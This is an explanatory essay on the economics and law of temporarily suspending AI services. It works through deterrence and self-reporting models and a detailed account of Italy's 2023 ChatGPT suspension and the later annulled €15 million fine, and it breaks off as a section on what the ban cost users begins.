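# Temporary suspension of AI services as an enforcement tool and its effects on incentives

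## Suspension, fines and consent decrees: how each is meant to change a company's behaviour

A temporary suspension is an official order that stops a service, or part of it, for a set time or until the company meets stated conditions. Regulators have used such orders against AI chatbots, image generators and driverless cars, mostly because they suspected that the service broke data protection law or endangered people. In an early and well-known case, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT went offline in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the Garante, the country's data protection authority.

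Regulators also have two older tools. A fine is money that a company pays to the state after a finding that it broke the law. A consent decree is a binding settlement in which a company accepts duties, such as outside audits or deleting data, usually without admitting fault. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, calls its version a consent order.

The tools differ most in timing. A fine punishes past conduct, often years later. A consent decree governs the company's conduct for years to come. A suspension stops the service immediately, and an authority may order one before it has established whether the company broke the law. Supporters of suspension value that speed, but most objections also stem from it.

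### The forms a suspension takes

In the European Union, the power to suspend an AI service comes mainly from the GDPR, the data protection law in effect since 2018. It lets data protection authorities limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. These orders formally cover only data processing, but a chatbot handles personal data in every account and nearly every conversation. A company banned from processing the data of people in a country therefore has little choice but to withdraw the service there until the ban ends.

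A suspension works by blocking access to the service in one country. The company can do this itself by refusing connections from that country's internet addresses, and it can reverse the block within hours. The state can also instruct network operators to stop the traffic. This doesn't require the company's cooperation, so it is the natural option against a foreign firm that does not respond to regulators. Determined users can get around either kind of block with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

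Removal from app stores is milder because it stops new downloads but often leaves existing users with access. A fast-growing company loses a good deal this way, but one that already has most of its likely customers loses little at first. Restricting a single feature, such as image generation or access for minors, is milder still. This works only if the fault is confined to that feature, and many faults in AI systems are not. A jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, works on the underlying model, and the same model may serve every feature the company sells.

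A rectification period is a deadline for a company to correct a fault, with a heavier measure to follow if it does not. This is the usual term in China, where the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and its local offices set such deadlines. Because the service may keep running in the meantime, a rectification period is often the threat of a suspension rather than a suspension itself, and this difference matters a great deal for whether companies admit their faults.

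### Deterrence and incapacitation

Deterrence prevents violations by making the expected penalty larger than the expected gain. It works on anyone who is watching, including companies that no regulator has yet looked at. Incapacitation prevents harm by making the activity impossible while an order lasts, and it works only on the company under the order. A fine can deter but not incapacitate, since the company can pay it and carry on as before. A suspension can do both, or only one. It might stop a data leak for a month without changing how any other company behaves, or frighten a whole industry although the suspended service was doing no harm.

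The standard economic account of deterrence goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), which assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Offenders, on this view, have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. A fine F, imposed with probability p, deters a company from a violation that brings a gain G when p × F exceeds G. If a violation is worth €100,000 and the chance of a fine is one in ten, the fine must exceed €1 million to deter it.

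Raising the probability of a fine by a tenth has the same effect on the expected fine as raising its size by a tenth, but the two don't always have the same effect on behaviour. Becker reported a common view among people with experience of the courts that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity, and he showed that this holds if offenders like risk. Founders of young technology companies may well like risk. If so, a modest sanction they are sure to face should deter them more than an enormous one they will probably never face.

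Fines also have a lower social cost than suspensions. Becker calculated society's loss from a punishment by multiplying the offender's loss by a coefficient, b. He put b at about zero for a fine, apart from the cost of collecting it, because other people receive what the offender pays. For most other penalties, including prison, he put it above one because they hurt third parties as well.

A suspension causes a total loss larger than the company's own, because users lose the service too. The company loses its margin (revenue less any costs that stop with the service) for each day of the order, and later the business of users who never return. Suppose a chatbot earns a margin of €30,000 a day and its 100,000 users each value a day's access at 50 cents more than they pay for it. Each day offline then costs the company €30,000 and the users €50,000, so the total loss is about 2.7 times the company's.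 Nobody collects the €80,000, although rivals gain some of the company's business and users who switch to them recover part of their loss.

For a suspension, the company's total loss from the order replaces the fine in the deterrence condition. A suspension of T days deters a violation when p × (m × T + L) exceeds G, where p is the probability of the sanction, m is the daily margin, L is the value of the users who leave for good, and G is the gain from the violation. The regulator chooses T but not L, which it can hardly estimate because L depends on how good the rival services are and how long users will wait. A regulator knows the exact size of a fine when it imposes one, but it learns how much a suspension cost the company only afterwards, if at all.

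Becker argued against orders of this kind. Writing about companies that restrain competition, he said that if the state levied fines equal to the harm, there would be "no point to cease and desist orders", because firms would voluntarily stop any conduct that harmed others more than it benefited them. This argument is relevant to AI services too, but it depends on a fine of the right size, raised to allow for the chance of escaping punishment, and a company able to pay it. Becker accepted that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds the offender's resources. He also noted that prison reduces offences, at least for a while, because people cannot commit them from a cell. This is the case for incapacitation, and it is strongest when the harm continues while the fine is disputed.

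The two purposes also call for suspensions of different lengths. A suspension meant only to stop harm (incapacitation) should last as long as the harm it prevents each day exceeds what it costs each day. The chatbot above should therefore stay off while it would otherwise do more than €80,000 of damage a day. The chance of detection doesn't affect this length, but a suspension meant to deter needs to be longer when the authority was less likely to catch the company. An order that runs "until the fault is corrected" is designed for incapacitation, and any deterrence is a by-product.

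### A small company and its runway

Many young AI companies spend more than they earn and cover the difference with investors' money. They therefore care about their runway, the number of days until their cash runs out. A company with €2 million in the bank, daily revenue of €30,000 and daily costs of €50,000 loses €20,000 a day, so its runway is 100 days.

A company with €2 million in the bank, €30,000 in daily revenue and €50,000 in daily costs would run out of money in 100 days. If a regulator suspended its service and its costs stayed the same, it would run out in 40 days. A fine of 4% of annual turnover, a percentage the GDPR uses for serious breaches, would come to €438,000 and leave the company enough money for 78 days, about three weeks less than without the fine. The revenue lost to a suspension would exceed that fine on the fifteenth day.

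The damage continues after the service comes back. After four weeks offline, the company has €600,000 left, which would last 30 days at its old rate of loss, or 26 days if it has permanently lost a tenth of its revenue. Without the order, it would have had enough for 72 days at that point.

Assuming that costs stay unchanged is harsh, because computing bills fall when nobody uses the service. If €15,000 of the daily costs stop, the company lasts 57 days instead of 40. It could also lay off staff, though it may need those engineers to repair the fault. Investors could provide money, but while they can easily estimate the effect of a €438,000 fine, they cannot do so for an order with no end date. A company under an open-ended suspension therefore looks for money when it is especially hard to raise.

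For a large company, by contrast, a fine can cost much more than a suspension. The GDPR's percentage applies to worldwide turnover, while a block in one country affects only the revenue from that country. If that country supplies 2% of a global company's revenue, four weeks offline there would cost about 0.15% of a year's revenue, and a fine of 4% would cost 26 times as much. A small company with only one market would lose 7.7% of a year's revenue in the same four weeks, nearly twice the fine. The large company's main concern about a suspension is that regulators elsewhere may copy the order.

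### Companies that cannot pay

So far the small company seems to need protection from suspension, but the size of the fine it could face is an argument against that. The GDPR caps fines for serious breaches at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so this company could owe up to ten times the cash it has.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) explained why a penalty larger than a company's assets deters no more than one equal to them. A person with $30,000 of assets treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly as he would one that made him liable for $30,000, because he can lose no more than he has. A judgment-proof company is one with too few assets to pay the penalty that would deter it. Such a company takes too little care and takes up risky activities it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm. Shavell's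 illustration is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant able to cause losses in the billions. In his model, when companies are liable for all harm whether or not they were careless, those with very few assets take no care at all, and care rises as assets grow. The problem is less severe where taking proper care frees a company from liability altogether, because the company then has more to gain from being careful.

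A fine deters a violation only if its size multiplied by the chance of being fined exceeds the gain (p × F > G). A company with €2 million can't pay more than that, so if the chance of a fine is one in ten, its expected fine is at most €200,000. A violation that brings in €300,000 is then profitable on average, however large a fine the law allows.

A suspension avoids that cap in one respect, because the authority has nothing to collect. A company with empty accounts still loses its service, and loses it immediately, while a fine may arrive after the founders have spent the money or wound the company up. A foreign company that keeps no assets within the regulator's reach also loses its service. But owners cannot lose more than the company is worth to them, whatever the penalty, so a firm ten days from bankruptcy has little left to lose from a suspension or a fine. Suspending such a firm stops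 the harm but probably doesn't deter others in the same position.

Small companies have little money, which makes fines less of a deterrent but also makes a suspension more likely to close them. The choice between the two should depend on how much harm the company could do compared with what it could pay. If a fault could cost the public €300,000, a company with €2 million can cover it, and a fine is the better tool because users keep their service. If a fault could cost €50 million, the threat of a fine would do little to deter the company, and the case for suspension is much stronger, even at the risk of closing it.

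Shavell discusses several other ways legislators can deal with judgment-proof companies. They can make liability insurance compulsory, which works if insurers can observe how careful a client is but otherwise makes the client even less careful. Checking how thoroughly a company tested a language model is much harder than checking whether a factory has sprinklers. Legislators can also require a minimum level of assets, which shuts out firms that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause but not for the worst case. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant might do several million dollars of damage but on average only about $100,000, so a $2 million requirement turns away operators who would gladly pay the $100,000. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) again found that such rules can improve decisions about risk while keeping poorer parties out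 of an activity they ought to be in. The other options are extending liability to parent companies, direct safety rules and criminal penalties. Shavell does not list suspension, but it most resembles direct safety regulation, where a company must take certain steps before it may carry on. Shavell warns that such regulation is only as good as the authority's ability to say what the steps should be, and this applies to suspension too.

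### What a consent decree adds

A company and a regulator sign a consent decree because each expects to do better than at trial. If the regulator has a 60% chance of winning a €438,000 fine in court, and a trial would cost each side €50,000, the company expects to lose €312,800 by fighting and the regulator expects to net €212,800. Any settlement between those figures suits both of them. The company can also take on obligations in place of part of the cash.

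Settlements weaken deterrence because a company signs only when it expects to come off better than at trial. They can also keep embarrassing facts from the public, and they produce no ruling to clarify the law for other companies. But a settlement keeps the service available to users and, unlike a fine or a suspension, lets the regulator see how the company works internally. Auditors who visit every year or two make it more likely that the next fault is found, and the regulator then has to prove only that the company broke the terms of its order.

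Some decrees go further and require the company to remove its own means of causing harm, for instance by deleting data it should not have collected. Braithwaite (2022) used the term "enforced self-incapacitation" and considered it a neglected idea with at least as much promise as deterrence. A company does something similar when it withdraws a dangerous feature without being ordered to, but under threat of regulatory action. Whether this works depends on how well the regulator can check compliance, which is difficult when the company has withdrawn a model capability rather than closed a building.

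In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed distinguishing wrongdoers who cannot pay from wrongdoers who are not caught, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. Suspension partly addresses the problem of companies that cannot pay, but it does little to help a regulator find faults and may well make wrongdoers harder to catch.

### Whether a company reports its own fault

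Companies usually learn of a fault before regulators do, from their logs, testers or customers. Self-reporting means telling the regulator before it finds out. Some companies may keep quiet instead. When California suspended Cruise's robotaxi permits in 2023, for example, state officials accused the company of withholding crash footage.

A simple model shows when a company that thinks only of cost will come forward. Let S be the cost of a suspension to the company, q the chance that the regulator orders one after a report, d the chance that the regulator discovers a fault the company has hidden, and K the extra penalty for hiding it. A company that reports expects to lose q × S. A company that hides the fault loses S + K if the regulator discovers it, and nothing otherwise, so it expects to lose d × (S + K). It reports if

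q × S ≤ d × (S + K).

Suppose a company would lose 10 units from a suspension (S = 10), and regulators suspend 80% of companies that report a problem (q = 0.8) and catch 20% of those that hide one (d = 0.2). The expected loss is then 8 from reporting and 0.2 × (10 + K) from hiding, where K is the extra penalty for hiding. K must be at least 30, three times the loss from the suspension, for the company to be no worse off reporting. If companies that report are given a rectification period and q falls to 0.1, the expected loss is 1 from reporting and at least 2 from hiding, so the company reports even if K is zero. In general, K must be at least S × (q/d − 1), and no extra penalty is needed when q is no higher than d.

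With S at 10, the smallest K that makes reporting worthwhile is:

| Chance of suspension after a report (q) | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If K is fixed by law and q is higher than d, a longer suspension makes hiding more attractive. With K at 30 and S at 10, the company is just willing to report. If S doubles to 20, it expects to lose 16 by reporting and 10 by hiding. An authority that lengthens its suspensions to deter faults may therefore hear about fewer of them. A firm worth only 25 cannot lose 40, however high the legislature sets K. The most it can expect to lose by hiding is 0.2 × 25, or 5, so with S at 10 it will report only if q is 0.5 or less. The authority has to encourage such firms to report by treating those that do leniently, because threatening a larger penalty does not increase what they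 can lose.

Leniency for companies that report their own faults need not weaken deterrence much. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement and finds two benefits: the state saves the effort of detecting those who come forward, and they face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. This works when the sanction for reporting is just below the expected sanction for hiding. If a hidden fault has a one in five chance of being discovered, and discovery means a ten-week suspension, a company that hides it expects to lose two weeks. If the regulator suspends companies that report for slightly less than two weeks, they will report, and the expected penalty for cutting corners stays almost the same. For AI services, the largest benefit may be a third one, that companies can repair faults before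 they spread because the regulator learns of them early. Companies must also believe the promise of leniency. If a regulator makes that promise and then suspends a company that reported a fault, after a week of angry headlines, other companies will think it more likely that they would be suspended for reporting too.

The model leaves out several influences on whether a company reports a fault. A report to the regulator can become evidence for users who sue, which discourages reporting however the regulator responds. Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage reporting, since disclosure publicises a fault that might have stayed unknown, but a cover-up that comes out does more damage than the fault. Reporting can also be a legal duty. Under the GDPR, for example, companies must normally notify the authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours, and a company that stays silent breaks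 a second rule. Finally, some managers report because they think they should.

Staff who speak up also change d. Angelucci and Han, who studied how the law should treat reports of corporate crime, observed that schemes for companies that report themselves offer lower corporate sanctions and often protect the employees involved as well. Schemes for individual employees are rare, and they do not deal with the employer in any systematic way. An engineer at the company with 100 days of runway cannot tell whether a call to the regulator will lead to a correction or put all her colleagues out of work, so she has more reason to stay silent when the likely suspension is more severe.

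The model also assumes that the company knows about its fault. A company that expects to be punished for whatever it finds may look less carefully, and a penalty for concealment cannot be applied to a fault that nobody in the company recorded.

### Graduated sanctions

To reward cooperative companies with leniency, a regulator needs milder measures to offer and harsher ones in reserve. *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, builds a theory around this idea and is best known for its enforcement pyramid. At the broad base, the regulator tries persuasion. If that fails, it sends warning letters, then imposes civil penalties, and so on up to criminal prosecution and the loss of a licence. In one of the book's pyramids, temporary suspension ranks above criminal prosecution and below only permanent revocation.

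*Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's online summary of the approach, says regulators should try the lower steps until they fail and let everyone see that they can escalate, because this makes cooperation at the bottom attractive. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) adds that the regulator should come back down once the company cooperates. A rectification period backed by a suspension is a small pyramid, and in the reporting model it works by keeping q low for companies that come forward.

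Ayres and Braithwaite also explained why a single drastic power can be worse than several modest ones. An agency that can only take a broadcaster off the air will almost never do so, because the public would accept it only in extreme cases. The harsh law therefore leads to lax enforcement, as the broadcaster knows. AI services are open to the same problem. Once millions of people use a chatbot for work every day, the threat to switch it off becomes less credible, and a regulator with no smaller sanction may end up doing nothing.

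Ayres and Braithwaite's evidence on disclosure came from Braithwaite's fieldwork with inspectors of coal mines and nursing homes. Inspectors who arrived as tough enforcers learned little, while those who arrived as friendly advisers got tips from managers and staff that they could use later if they needed to get tough. This evidence is suggestive, but inspectors can walk through mines and nursing homes, and few AI regulators have comparable access. Ayres and Braithwaite also conceded that persuasion fails with a profit-driven company that meets the regulator only once, such as the maker of a foreign app with no office in the country and no plans to open one. Some harm is also too urgent for a regulator to start with persuasion.

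It is disputed how well responsive regulation works overall. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), which introduced a review of the international literature by Jeroen van der Heijden of Victoria University of Wellington, nobody yet knows whether it does better on average than the alternatives, or under what circumstances it works best. Braithwaite listed publications that he counts as evidence that it works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. The pyramid is best regarded as a sensible design whose advantage over simpler ones is unproven.

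### Proportionality

Courts in the European Union and many other legal systems also ask whether a measure was proportionate, meaning that it suited its aim, it went no further than necessary, and its harms did not outweigh its benefits.

A suspension order can fail the suitability part of the proportionality test if it does not protect the people at risk. Removing an app does little for users who already have it, and a block does little if most users can evade it. Suspensions are most vulnerable on necessity, because a court will ask whether a milder measure, such as restricting one feature, requiring an age check or setting a deadline, would have worked equally well. The regulator has some room on this question in the first days, when it may know very little about how a model behaves, and a partial restriction that a jailbreak defeats would not work equally well. That room shrinks as the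 company supplies information and offers repairs, so an order that was lawful on its first day can become unlawful by its thirtieth. The last part of the test weighs the harm the order prevents against the losses to the company and its users, which is close to the economic rule for how long incapacitation should last.

Under this test, a regulator would struggle to justify keeping a service offline after the danger has passed in order to deter other companies, since a fine would send the same warning without disrupting users. Legally, a suspension has to be justified mainly by the harm it stops, even where legislators wanted the power as a deterrent.

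### Comparing one suspension with another

Cases can be compared by asking five questions. First, what triggered the order? User complaints, press reports, inspections and confessions by the company imply quite different chances of detection. Second, how quickly was the order issued, and had the authority established a violation by then or only suspected one? Third, what did the company change before the service returned, and would it have made those changes anyway? Fourth, who was harmed by the suspension, counting users and businesses that relied on the service as well as the company? Fifth, what could other companies learn from the order about disclosure, and in particular, did a company that came forward fare better than one that kept quiet?

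## Italy and ChatGPT: a four-week suspension and a fine that was annulled

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and, by its own account, did not expect it to become a mass consumer product. The company had no office in the European Union at the time. On 20 March 2023 a bug in an open-source software library let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial credit card details of some paying subscribers. OpenAI fixed the bug that day and later emailed everyone whose data might have leaked, including 440 people in Italy.

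OpenAI reported the breach to the Irish Data Protection Commission on 23 March, within the 72 hours the GDPR allows. The company was about to open an Irish subsidiary and assumed that the Irish authority would tell the other authorities. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali received no notification and opened an investigation because of press reports, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which it later fined the company.

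### The order of 30 March

Ten days after the bug, the Garante's president signed order no. 112 on his own authority. He used an urgent procedure under which the order would lapse unless the full board of four approved it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). The board approved it on 8 April.

*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds for the order. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data. It had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. Nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's terms excluded them.

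The leak drew the Garante's attention to the service but was not one of the grounds. The authority objected to faults that had existed since the launch. This extends the reporting model in the previous section. A company deciding whether to disclose a bug has to consider the penalty for the bug and for whatever else the regulator then finds. OpenAI had little choice about disclosure, because users had seen the stray conversation titles and talked about them publicly.

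Order no. 112 limited OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done. The order did not block the website, but OpenAI responded by cutting off access from Italy. Read literally, the order also covered Italians whose data OpenAI had gathered from the web for training. The withdrawal protected Italian users from the alleged faults but did little for Italians who had never used the service, since a user in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about somebody in Milan.

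### Nine conditions

OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, and its top managers spoke to the board by video two days later. In letters of 6 and 7 April, it offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order. In order no. 114 of 11 April, the board promised to lift the limitation once OpenAI had met seven conditions, due by 30 April, and set two more with later deadlines. The conditions below come from the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), and OpenAI's responses come from the decision on the fine.

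| Condition | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it trains its models on their data | 30 April | Published one in its privacy policy and help centre |
| 2. Give people, including non-users, a tool to object to training on data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added a form for European users, and an email address |
| 3. Let people correct false information that ChatGPT generates about them, or have their data erased if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, and said it was still researching correction |
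| 4. Show the privacy notice before sign-up, and to existing users on their return | 30 April | Linked to it on the home, login and sign-up pages, and showed existing users a window with the links |
| 5. Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. Let users object to training on their own data | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
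| 7. Add an age gate that excludes minors by the age they state | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth, refused those under 13, and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who confirmed a parent's consent |
| 8. Submit a plan for real age checks, and start them by 30 September | 31 May | Sent a list of options on 31 May, and chose the age-checking firm Yoti on 29 September |
| 9. Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview, bought space in two newspapers and put up a web page, without the Garante's agreement |

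OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. (PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) dates the return to 11 April, but order no. 114 kept the limitation in place until OpenAI complied.)

The Garante did not get everything it asked for. It ordered an age gate that shut out minors, but OpenAI's let teenagers in if they ticked a box confirming parental consent. A twelve-year-old could pass it by entering a false date of birth. OpenAI also had no reliable way to correct what ChatGPT generated about a person. It later told the Garante that it corrected errors where it could, for instance by further training, and otherwise kept the person's information out of the answers.

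The two later conditions went less smoothly. In the autumn, a day before OpenAI's deadline, Yoti began checking ages in Italy by estimating them from a selfie, scanning an identity document or authorising a small credit card payment. On 18 May the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had gone ahead with the campaign without consulting it. OpenAI then proposed messages on national television and radio, but in June the Garante replied that the plans fell below its expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

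The hardest question, the legal basis for training, remained unresolved. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data only on one of a few listed grounds, which include a contract with the person, the person's consent, and "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest requires the company to have a good reason of its own that the person's rights do not outweigh. It was OpenAI's only realistic choice, because a contract cannot cover people who never signed up to ChatGPT, and nobody can ask consent from everyone who has ever appeared on a web page. The Garante let OpenAI rely on legitimate interest and reserved the right to review that choice later.

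### The fine

The investigation continued while ChatGPT was back in use. The Garante sent questions in April and October 2023, and OpenAI took 45 days to answer each time. In January 2024 the authority served formal charges. OpenAI filed a written defence in March and had a hearing in April.

Much of the argument about training concerned dates. The Garante wanted proof that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis before it began processing the data. OpenAI produced a risk assessment whose first draft was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch, and an undated assessment of its legitimate interest. It argued that the GDPR had not applied to it before the launch because it had no office or customers in Europe. The dispute was thus about whether OpenAI had completed the required legal work in time, a narrower question than whether a company may train a model on web data at all.

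The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in decision no. 755 of 2 November 2024, published on 20 December. It charged the company with failing to notify the regulator of the breach, identify a legal basis, provide an adequate privacy policy, check users' ages and run the 2023 campaign. Chiara (2025), a journal report on the decision, also lists breaches of the rules on accuracy and on children's consent. The Garante ordered the campaign again, this time for six months.

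OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome. Filing the appeal automatically suspended the campaign, and on 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine too, provided that OpenAI gave a guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May. On 18 March 2026, in judgment no. 4153/2026, the court annulled the whole decision, released the guarantee and left each side to pay its own legal costs. The fine therefore cost OpenAI only legal fees and the price of the guarantee, and the campaign, which the Garante had ordered twice, never ran.

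### The one-stop-shop rule and the annulment

The court annulled the fine because it held that the Garante no longer had the power to impose it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that processes data across several EU countries answers to one lead authority, the one in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. The lead authority decides in cooperation with the other authorities concerned. If a company has no establishment in the EU, every national authority can act against it on its own territory.

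OpenAI was in that second position in March 2023. It had incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March, but the Irish authority did not formally recognise the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. That was three weeks after the Italian authority brought its charges and almost nine months before it imposed the fine.

The Garante argued that it kept its power over breaches that were complete before that date, such as the missing notification, and it sent the files on continuing breaches to Ireland. The judge rejected this distinction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national authorities. She read the opinion to mean that if the lead authority changes before a final decision, a pending case moves to the new one. The opinion mentions continuing breaches, but only as the cases where the question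 "mainly" arises. She added that a court should not have to examine the merits of a breach to learn who may judge it, and noted that other authorities had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland. She did not need to consider OpenAI's nine other objections, including that the fine was unfair.

Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can still punish the old breaches. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, expects the Irish authority to take them up, so that the file "merely changes hands". Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026), doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there, in which case nobody can. Their objection seems strong for the data breach notification, which was due in March 2023. The court did not rule on Ireland's powers, and Christakis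 and Monga think the question may be one for the EU's Court of Justice.

It is unclear whether the Garante appealed. In June 2026, PPC Land still described an appeal to Italy's supreme court as a possibility. As of November, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) still ended with the annulment, although such trackers can miss filings.

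PPC Land concludes that any foreign AI company can now launch in Europe, undergo the first emergency measures, and then open a subsidiary in a country of its choice before any fine is imposed. This slightly overstates the attraction, because the subsidiary also brings a permanent regulator for everything the company does afterwards. But the ruling does give companies an incentive to act quickly once charges seem likely.

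The rule also affects regulators' incentives. As an exception, the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months in urgent cases. The court mentioned this exception and found that it did not apply to the fine. A national authority acting alone against a company with a lead regulator elsewhere therefore cannot fine it but can still briefly suspend its service in an emergency, a step that is harsher for users than a fine.

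### Whether the emergency was real

OpenAI had no chance to answer before the order took effect. On 4 April, five days after suspending the service, the Garante first asked how ChatGPT worked, how it kept out children and what had happened on 20 March. Until then, its evidence came largely from press reports and OpenAI's published terms and privacy policy. This was enough to show that the policy did not mention non-users and that ChatGPT had no age check, which anyone could see by signing up. It showed less about how OpenAI trained its models.

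The critics' best argument is that the order did not need to be so urgent. A contributor to an Italian mailing list who signed as Antonio (2023) complained three days after the order that it gave no reasons for such haste, and guessed that the leak was the cause. But OpenAI had fixed the leak on the day it happened, and the remaining faults were four months old. Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened investigations of the same product that spring and left it running, although children there would have needed protection just as quickly as children in Italy.

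In its press release *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante gave a different account of the urgency, which it said would end once OpenAI had met the conditions on notices, legal basis and people's rights. On this view, each day of unlawful processing did new harm, and waiting for a full reply would have let the processing continue until mid-May. No lead authority existed to act for the whole EU, so the law provided for the Garante to act alone. The Garante also moved quickly once OpenAI came forward, holding a meeting after six days and listing its conditions after twelve.

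This reply justifies speed better than it justifies a suspension without warning. The most plausible urgent harm was to children, yet the Garante let ChatGPT return with an age gate that any child could get past and did not require real checks until the end of September. It evidently thought the risk tolerable for five more months. OpenAI met the seven conditions in 17 days, which suggests that a three-week rectification period, backed by the threat of suspension, could have produced much the same changes while Italians kept the service. It is harder to say whether a company with no European office would have taken such a threat seriously. The Rome court reviewed only the fine, not the 2023 order.

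### Whether the order achieved what the fine did not

The legal scholar Theodore Christakis has nevertheless credited the order with results that the fine never had. In *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written for the Cross-Border Data Forum the day after the annulment, he pointed out that within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, introduced an opt-out from training and deployed age verification "because a regulator forced the issue". The order came ten days after the leak and changed the product within a month. The fine took 19 months, and the court annulled it nearly three years after the leak.

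OpenAI deployed the age gate within weeks, but Yoti's checks did not come until the autumn. Some of the other work had started before the order. OpenAI and its lawyers began documenting a legal basis in January 2023, and on 14 March the company added legitimate interest to its privacy policy. The policy still contained nothing about people who did not use ChatGPT, and OpenAI had published it only in English. The order probably brought forward the paperwork on legal basis, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that OpenAI was already planning a notice for non-users or an age gate.

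Christakis also credits wider European pressure, including investigations in other countries and the task force the authorities formed in April 2023, with helping to push OpenAI to establish itself in Europe. The dates weaken this claim somewhat, since OpenAI said it was already working on its Irish subsidiary before the leak, and it incorporated the subsidiary six days before the Italian order.

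Order no. 114 required tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered its objection form to users across Europe, perhaps because several other authorities were asking similar questions. Only the Garante had demanded real age checks, and OpenAI introduced them only in Italy. Convenience could also explain the difference, since a web form costs no more to offer in 27 countries than in one, while selfie checks put off customers. Italy's action explains the timing, though, because Italy was the only country to set a deadline and the only one where OpenAI had lost its users.

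OpenAI's record on the nine conditions gives some idea of what the suspension added. Two days before the deadline, it had met the seven conditions for returning to the Italian market, though with the shortcomings on age and correction. It departed from the Garante's terms on the information campaign, which was due after the service had returned. The comparison is rough, because a campaign needs agreement on content and a web form does not, and OpenAI did keep to the timetable for age checks. But the Garante had reserved the right to suspend the service again if OpenAI fell short, and it chose to count the campaign failure towards the fine instead.

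The fine could not have changed the product much. The Garante judged OpenAI's conduct as of 30 March 2023, before any of the improvements, and apart from the campaign the penalty addressed only past conduct. It would have been valuable as a way to show other companies what the law required and the penalty they risked by ignoring it. Christakis similarly distinguishes regulatory pressure that improves one company's practices from a formal decision that sets a precedent. The emergency order could not set such a precedent, because the Garante issued it on suspicion and lifted it through negotiation. When the fine was annulled, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

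## What the Italian ChatGPT ban cost its users

Italian users lost ChatGPT without warning on Friday 31 March 2023 and got it back on 28 April, while users in the rest of the European Union kept it throughout. Economists rarely get such good conditions for measuring what a tool is worth, because people who choose to use a new tool usually differ from people who don't, and researchers learn little about the tool by comparing the two groups. In Italy everyone lost access on the same day, for privacy reasons unrelated to the economy. Several research teams therefore treated the ban as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that resembles a deliberate trial.

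The studies mainly use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change over the same dates in countries that kept ChatGPT. Suppose Italian developers uploaded 100 pieces of code in the week before the ban and 90 in the week after, while French developers went from 100 to 96. The method assumes that Italian uploads would also have fallen by 4 without the ban, and attributes the remaining drop of 6 to the ban.

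This comparison works only if Italy and the other countries would have followed parallel trends without the ban. Researchers check whether the trends were parallel in earlier weeks, or run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for a date when nothing happened. Neither check rules out the effect of some other Italian event in April 2023. Sampling many thousands of people doesn't solve this problem, because people in the same country lived through the same national events. The margins of error in these studies are therefore probably too narrow.

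### Software developers

Most of the evidence on individual users comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub keeps a public, timestamped record of what each user does in open projects.

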